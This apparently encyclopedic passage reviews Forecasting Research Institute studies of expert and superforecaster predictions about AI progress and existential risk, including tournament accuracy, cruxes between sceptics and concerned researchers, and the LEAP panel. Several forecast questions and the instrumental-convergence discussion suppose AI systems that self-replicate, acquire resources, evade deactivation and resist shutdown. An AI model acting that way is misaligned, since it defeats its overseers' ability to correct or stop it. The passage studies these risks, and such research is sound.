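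When the interview appeared in September 2024, FRI had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter, since a change of format that cut the AI experts' 3% estimate by a factor of only 100 would reduce it to 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' estimate.

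### Outside review and the journal version

FRI's original report ran to more than 750 pages, and Karger advised most people to read only the summary. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published two reviews of it in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *Deep Analysis*, a comparison the Unjournal commissioned from Anthropic's AI model Claude, the points for improvement included data sharing, question framing and the choice of experts.

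The *International Journal of Forecasting* published an 18-page version under a new title in 2025. Its abstract highlights the failure to converge and the explanation based on confirming evidence. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge there that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

In Claude's assessment, some of the changes might reflect the reviewers' comments, but FRI had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical analysis. The Unjournal treats this assessment as tentative and has invited the study's authors to respond. The extra analysis would have been useful for the AI figures, since a median from 29 experts could shift noticeably with a slightly different group.

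## How accurate the tournament's short-run forecasts were

In September 2025 FRI published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its first check of the XPT forecasts against real events. By the middle of that year, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Most of the figures below come from FRI's summary of the report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

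### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Superforecasters and experts both thought the AI results unlikely. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
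| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The probabilities for the three benchmarks are presumably for a score at least as high as the actual one, since 43.5% would be far too high for one exact score.

Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH early in the tournament, so participants had already had one warning about that benchmark. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the resolution of a separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

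The experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, so "They were all wrong," from the headline of Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), is too harsh on them, at least for that result. The description fits the superforecasters better, because they gave three of the four results less than a 10% chance.

On climate technology, the median forecasts for 2024 were wrong in the opposite direction:

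| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Tonnes of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all six of these questions, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI was the field where it happened. Six questions are too few to establish this tendency, especially since the AI and climate experts were mostly different people. But the pattern is a reason to be cautious about attributing the experts' better AI forecasts to better judgment.

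### The Olympiad forecast

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students, with six problems worth 42 points in total. No AI system could earn a single point in 2023, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of a gold medal, and 35 in 2025, just enough for gold, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). OpenAI also announced a gold-level result in 2025.

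The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% forecast has a score of (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The two scores are close, but the experts gave the event 3.7 times as much probability. If this were the only evidence, an observer who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, or 79% to 21%.

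One bad score does not show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, and one with an 8.6% chance about once in 12. Other informed people had also thought gold unlikely. In a discussion quoted on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tentatively gave 8% for a gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, gave at least 16% for a similar challenge. A 16% forecast of gold would still have received a Brier score of 0.71.

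The medal also depended partly on that year's problems. Epoch AI, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), pointed out that both companies' systems solved the same five problems, none harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved, and a second problem like it might have delayed the gold. But AI had been unlucky in 2024, when it missed gold by one point. Whatever the exact date of the medal, the systems had clearly improved faster than the superforecasters expected.

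### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Experts led on the AI questions, but across all questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. Questions on other subjects, probably including hydrogen and carbon capture, must have offset the experts' advantage on AI.

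Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to the 3rd percentile. XPT participants had months to work on the questions, teammates to correct them and prizes for accuracy, so the gap may reflect effort as much as ability.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For instance, a rule that always predicts no nuclear attack scores perfectly until there is one, while a careful forecaster who gives a 2% chance is penalized slightly every time.

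This makes the rules a poor guide for AI, despite their good overall record. A forecast of no change, made in October 2022, would have put the best MATH score at about 50%. Extending the trend would have come closer, but the result would have depended heavily on how the forecaster drew the line, because Minerva's score had been a sudden jump.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median could not correct the errors on the AI benchmarks, because most people were wrong in the same direction.

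### How much the AI results can show

The four AI results in the table make up about a tenth of the 38 questions, although some other indicators of AI progress also resolved. The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, by ratios of 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad.

If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. An observer who had trusted both groups equally would then be 98% confident that the experts were the better guide to AI benchmarks. At the other extreme, the four questions might all measure the same thing. The evidence would then be worth only about as much as one typical question, or 2.8 to 1, and the observer would be 74% confident. (Both figures are rough, because they treat each benchmark as a yes/no question about reaching the actual score.)

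The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Better large language models drove the gains on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so a forecaster who underestimated these models would have been wrong on all three. The Olympiad looks more independent judging by DeepMind's 2024 entry, which combined two specialised mathematical systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, but less so judging by the 2025 results. About half of the systems with claimed gold-level scores that year worked entirely in ordinary language, according to *The Shape of Math To Come*, and both gold-level systems that Epoch AI discussed were experimental language models.

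By a standard formula, *n* measurements that all have a correlation of *r* with each other carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, which is only a guess, the four questions count as 1.6 independent questions, and the evidence still favours the experts, but by about 5 to 1 rather than 65 to 1.

Forecasts of spending add more independent evidence than another exam would. XPT participants predicted how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports median answers of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. The superforecasters again expected the slowest change. Their forecasts implied that this spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year, while the experts' implied 6% to 20%. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracked the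 industry, ranged from 34% to 91%.

Another weakness is the small number of experts. Only some of the 32 AI experts answered each short-run question, so a few unusually optimistic or pessimistic ones could have changed the group's probabilities a lot.

### Accuracy and beliefs about existential risk

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run estimates deserved more trust, but the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

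In 2023, FRI reported that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. If skill at predicting other forecasters were a good proxy for skill at predicting events, the most accurate participants should also have given lower estimates. They didn't, which weakens the argument for trusting the lower estimates but doesn't support the higher ones.

Noisy scores could also explain the lack of a correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflected skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear in the data as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation that small is at the edge of what a conventional significance test can detect. The XPT data are therefore stronger evidence against a strong relationship than against a modest one.

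The tournament's 38 questions are well short of the roughly 100 needed to tell skill from luck, and most participants answered only some of them. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of forecasting competitions, found that psychological tests help predict who will be accurate when past results are scarce, and that past accuracy becomes the better predictor as results accumulate. The questions also covered different subjects, so an accurate forecast of the price of hydrogen is weak evidence of good judgment about AI.

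More questions like these would not necessarily solve the problem, because the two sides gave much the same answers to many of those already asked. Avital Morris, writing with FRI about plans for a second tournament, acknowledged that such questions had failed as early signs of existential risk. Even perfectly measured accuracy on them would be little evidence of who is right about 2100.

The AI benchmarks did separate the two groups, so they are more informative, but mainly about the speed of progress. Many sceptics in the XPT had expected AI progress to slow down, and the results count against that expectation. The results don't show whether regulators would step in or whether an AI would have any reason to harm people. A superforecaster could accept that AI had improved faster than expected and still reasonably keep a low estimate of extinction risk.

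Morris described a more direct test, in which FRI would tell participants how the short-run questions had resolved and ask whether they would change their long-run forecasts. A superforecaster who had given Olympiad gold a 2% chance might then raise their estimate of AI risk, or explain why the result made no difference. FRI also planned to compare the five million words of written reasoning with the outcomes, to see which kinds of argument accompanied accurate forecasts.

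### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Among those on AI, superforecasters and AI experts differ most clearly on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the AI experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

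The AI experts' 9% comes from just five people, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The median for experts from all fields was 3%, based on 12 to 15 forecasts, which would reduce the possible evidence in the experts' favour to 3 to 1. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' answers to this question shrank by 42%, while the spread among the AI experts roughly tripled. Because there were only five AI experts, one person changing their forecast could account for much of that increase.

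The question also depends on how the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines AGI. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in the survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They may have expected Bostrom to use a looser definition than the survey's, but Hadshar also found inconsistencies in participants' answers that definitions do not easily explain. For example, about 26% of superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

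Superforecasters and AI experts also forecast when a single AI system would meet a more concrete set of criteria: passing a two-hour Turing test, answering questions well across many fields, solving interview-level programming problems and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' from 2029 to 2100. If such a system appears by the end of 2030, it will be earlier than the superforecasters' whole range and near the start of the experts'.

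Other 2030 questions cover US spending on computing research, the share of US output from software and information services, and the share of people in OECD countries who are working or looking for work. These are relevant to the two groups' dispute about AI's economic effects. There are also questions on global temperature and, again, on hydrogen and carbon capture. Some results won't show which group was more accurate, because the two groups' forecasts were similar. For example, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

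## The search for the causes of disagreement about AI risk

Karger and colleagues reported that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views. FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject. It asked eleven people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were concerned that it would to work out together why they disagreed. Psychologists call this method adversarial collaboration. Opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project and its results.

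### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. In the study, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

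The format addressed several complaints about the tournament. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

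| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. The sceptics' mean also fell slightly, moving away from the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI since GPT-4's release. The debate itself may therefore have narrowed the gap by even less than 5 points.

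Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

### Scoring a crux

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI chose 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and developed four questions for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, using the fact that the weighted average of the two conditional forecasts must equal a participant's overall forecast of catastrophe.

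The "value of information" of a question is the gain in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from updating their forecast on the answer. If *p* is the forecaster's original probability of catastrophe and *q* is their probability after an answer, the expected gain from that answer is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). The value of information is the average of the gains from "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is.

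In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it does not, she would lower it to 15.7%. Measured with base-10 logarithms, she would learn 0.0080 from a "yes" and 0.0027 from a "no", an average of 0.0045 when weighted by the probability she gives each answer. She would learn 0.217 from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, so the crux provides about 2% of the most she could learn. This percentage was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

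A related measure, "value of discrimination", compares two people. It is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. The question that did best on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. These are the forecasts of two participants, under the aliases FRI gave them:

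| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI combined the two probabilities of "yes" by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic measure, the disagreement falls by 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues report a fall of 1.22 points, apparently by applying that percentage to the original gap.)

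A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The question is still expected to narrow their disagreement, because a "no" is more likely and would leave Yael less worried. The concerned participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would bring the danger closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught these abilities in time. Even so, this was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

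Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, halved their estimates. The sceptics' median would not change. This question was expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, because the researchers probably won't change their minds that much, and the concerned group would become more worried if they didn't.

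### Where the groups agreed and disagreed

The groups gave similar answers to several questions about the years to 2030. Both gave a median probability of 20% to AI becoming a sharply partisan issue in the United States and 5% to a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment. The median probability of an enforced international pause of at least six months in AI research was 3% among sceptics and 5% in the concerned group.

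The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed more about signs of danger and about some government responses. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the sceptics gave 10%. Although the sceptics were counting on society to respond to danger, they expected few alarming events by 2030, so they may have thought little would prompt such a law. Learning whether the government would require testing would not have changed either group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

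Faster economic growth was also a poor indicator of AI risk. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. But only ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe. Eight thought it would lower the risk, and four saw no effect. Some argued that AI must be under control if the economy is growing that fast.

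The two groups' longer-term forecasts were more alike. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group gave an 88% chance. FRI also asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

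| Chance of at least one bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

These figures do not add up exactly because they are medians of separate answers. The totals are similar partly because the definition is broad. The sceptics' estimates for extinction by 2100 were only a few hundredths of a percent. Still, the totals show that many sceptics expected serious trouble eventually. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

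The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and businesses to adopt AI slowly. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, while the concerned group gave 4%.

A reader of the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) objected to its focus on extinction, which the reader thought about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The reader also asked whether "displacing humans" would include people choosing to follow good advice from AI. But wording explains only some of the disagreement. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still 1% and 32%.

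### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement with the other side's arguments, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and a deeper difference in worldview. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that only the last two had significant evidence behind them.

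There is moderate evidence that poor engagement didn't cause the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did. But people can summarise an argument without taking it seriously, and some participants still felt misunderstood. Karger said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement. Nobody spent more than about 100 hours, so the study can't rule out that possibility either.

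Different expectations for the next few years would explain the disagreement if learning the answer to some near-term question would bring the two sides to similar estimates. FRI found that none of its 2030 questions would come close to doing this.

That result is weaker than it looks, partly because the sceptics' expected changes had to be small. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise the estimate to 1%. FRI also asked about one event at a time, and several alarming events together might change a sceptic's mind far more than any one of them would. The later forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities on another person's chain of events, which could help locate the step where the two people disagree.

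The two remaining explanations are hard to separate. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would also lead them to expect dangerous AI later. The concerned group started from the observation that humans, a more intelligent species, had driven many large mammals extinct.

The groups also differed on how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. The concerned group was willing to rely on theoretical arguments, for example those for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. Many sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see it happen in real systems before treating it as likely. This fits the sceptics' forecasts on the METR question, where a "yes" would have raised their median risk estimate tenfold, to 1%. The rest of the case for a difference in worldview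 rests mostly on FRI's interpretation of participants' comments rather than on tested results.

### Conditional trees

Perhaps the groups did not find strong cruxes because they needed better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to produce such questions. (Tegan McCaslin had received one of the LTFF's 2019 grants for independent research.) A conditional tree is a chain of possible events in which each event changes the probability of what follows. In the paper's example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5.

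FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, often for 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate. They revised their estimate as if the event had happened, then named a second event for a later date, such as 2050. They repeated the process for a third event. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

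Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. One resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems restrict people's lives on a large scale, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and FRI used their answers, along with other criteria, to choose a shortlist. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question and on popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The scores below are average values of information, as a percentage of the maximum.

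| Best questions from the interviews | Score | Best questions from the platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success of "superalignment" | 0.28% |
| AI restricts voting, movement or access to money | 3.55% | AI passes a Turing test that two technologists bet on | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Emulation of a brain | 0.23% |
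| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (*p* = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

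The comparison favours the interview questions in some ways. Metaculus and Manifold users pick questions that interest them, and the questions from those platforms had not been chosen for their relevance to extinction. The eight superforecasters also helped choose the shortlist, so it was more likely to include questions they had overrated. However, FRI had added two randomly chosen interview questions from the lower-ranked half, and these came 13th and 20th out of 23, ahead of some of the platform questions.

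Individual ratings also varied widely around the averages. The high score for the question about voting, movement and money depended on one very positive rating, and every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it. FRI addressed one weakness of the adversarial collaboration by asking the superforecasters for estimates under all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions.

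Conducting the interviews and writing 75 questions took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with fewer questions, perhaps with help from language models. Anyone can now forecast the extinction question and four of the best indicators in Metaculus' public series *Conditional Trees* (2024), which runs until 2100.

### Small, hand-picked samples

Both studies relied on a few people whom FRI found largely through its funder and its own contacts. In the conditional-trees study, 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction from AI above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put it at 3%. In both studies most of the sceptics were superforecasters and the worried participants were specialists, so the results cannot separate the effects of opinion, profession and social circle.

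FRI's researchers acknowledge these limits. Rosenberg and colleagues say they kept the adversarial collaboration small to get more time from carefully chosen people, and they warn that the sample was too small to rank many of the cruxes reliably. McCaslin and colleagues say they did not need representative experts because they wanted to develop a method and see whether it produced better questions.

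That is a reasonable defence of the interviews but a weaker one of the scores, which show what would change the minds of eight sceptical superforecasters. All eight had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies are not independent evidence about what superforecasters find persuasive.

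## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's studies of disagreement relied on a few dozen people, too few to show what any profession thought about AI. In June 2025, FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends five or six forecasting questions to a much larger group roughly once a month. Earlier surveys of AI researchers had mostly used a new sample each time. FRI plans to continue the panel until 2028.

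*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and its first three surveys, which FRI calls waves. At least one survey was completed by 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Open Philanthropy and an individual donor, Craig Falls, funded the research. Open Philanthropy's contribution probably included its $1,071,000 grant to FRI for a panel of AI experts.

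### Recruitment and pay

FRI wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It listed highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated papers at AI conferences, leading economists, contributors to large AI models, employees of well-funded AI companies, and staff at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. It also invited people from *TIME*'s lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined, and let invited experts recommend others.

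The lists for the four fields contained about 4,000 people, of whom 280, or 7%, completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% in policy but only 3.5% in industry. Most of the other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of FRI's original target group but 28% of respondents, while employees of the leading AI labs made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents.

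FRI corrects for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, as opinion pollsters do. After weighting, effective altruists made up 12% of the expert sample and lab employees 16%, and the main results barely changed. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that FRI measured. If the lab employees who expect the fastest progress are the least likely to answer surveys, giving more weight to their colleagues will not recover their views.

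Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. Despite the lower pay, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey in the first three waves, about twice as long as the median expert. FRI also offers prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. Participants wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by only 4%.

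### Forecasts for 2030 and 2040

The first wave covered AI progress in general, the second covered science, and the third covered adoption and social effects. These are some of the median forecasts:

| Forecast | Recent value | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 4.1% | 18% | 10% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
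| Papers in three sciences that engage with AI, 2030 | 3% | 30% | 21% |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 0% | 25% | 15% |

The forecasts of work hours may be slightly too low because FRI showed participants a recent value of 2%, from an early draft of the study it relied on. The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, and 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship daily, up from 6%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of all the comparisons for 2030 and more in 21%.

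FRI also asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of developments by their effect on society. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7; electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8; agriculture is at 9; and the rise of humans is at 10. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8, and the public gave 43%.

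These are large effects, but the heads of AI companies had predicted much larger ones. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Amodei also said that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. The median expert, by contrast, expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% implied by the recent trend.

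### Disagreement within groups

FRI compared the four kinds of expert in LEAP with each other in 408 ways, and 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. These results provide little support for economists' reputation for doubting AI progress, or for AI company employees' reputation for exaggerating it.

Superforecasters and experts also gave similar answers to most questions, with superforecasters usually expecting slightly less progress. Drug discovery was an exception, as the median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of new drug sales in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts had disagreed by a factor of eight about the probability of extinction caused by AI. LEAP's first three waves included no questions about extinction, so they do not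 show whether this gap has closed.

Forecasts varied far more between individual experts than between professions. A quarter of the experts expected AI to assist with 9% of work hours or less in 2030, and another quarter expected 30% or more. For drug sales in 2040, a quarter forecast 10% or less and another quarter forecast 50% or more.

Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the overall spread came from disagreement between participants and how much from each person's own uncertainty. For most quantities, participants gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. FRI fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged these distributions. The variance of the average distribution equals the average variance within individual forecasts plus the variance between their means. For example, if two experts expect 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10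 percentage points, the variance is 100 within forecasts and 100 between them, so each source accounts for half the total.

Across all such questions, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement among experts for 51%. A policymaker who consults one expert may therefore hear a range that covers only about half of the variation in expert opinion, even if that expert is candid about being unsure. Consulting a second expert from another field would not help much more than consulting one from the same field.

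### The 23% error

In the first wave, FRI described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues initially and incorrectly reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the "slow" one a 28% chance.

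FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was the average expert's guess at the share of panellists who would choose "rapid", not an estimate of that scenario's probability.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem. Another user, titotal, explained why the two numbers differ in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it even if it did not. The expert should then expect about 36% of panellists to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered that 23% of panellists would choose it would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

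The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. FRI penalises the square of the error, so the expert above does best by giving the average, 36%. If FRI penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely future. Few participants probably worked this out during the survey, after reading more than three pages of instructions and scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks others probably did too. If so, the answers mix probabilities with guesses at vote shares, and a correction to the report cannot separate them.

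FRI corrected both the paper and the launch post within about a month. It defended asking about the panel's future opinion, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote can settle the question and let FRI score the forecasts. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings. titotal accepted this but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general. He proposed asking for the probability directly as well as including a question that FRI could score.

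Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, which the correction did not address. That scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Participants who expected less progress than this still had to choose among the three scenarios, and seeing it described as "slow" may have raised their expectations. FRI has continued to use slow and rapid scenarios in later waves.

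### From AI research to AGI

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and the industry behind it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. FRI also asked when three companies would each be worth at least $10 billion and have no more than five full-time employees. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2032.

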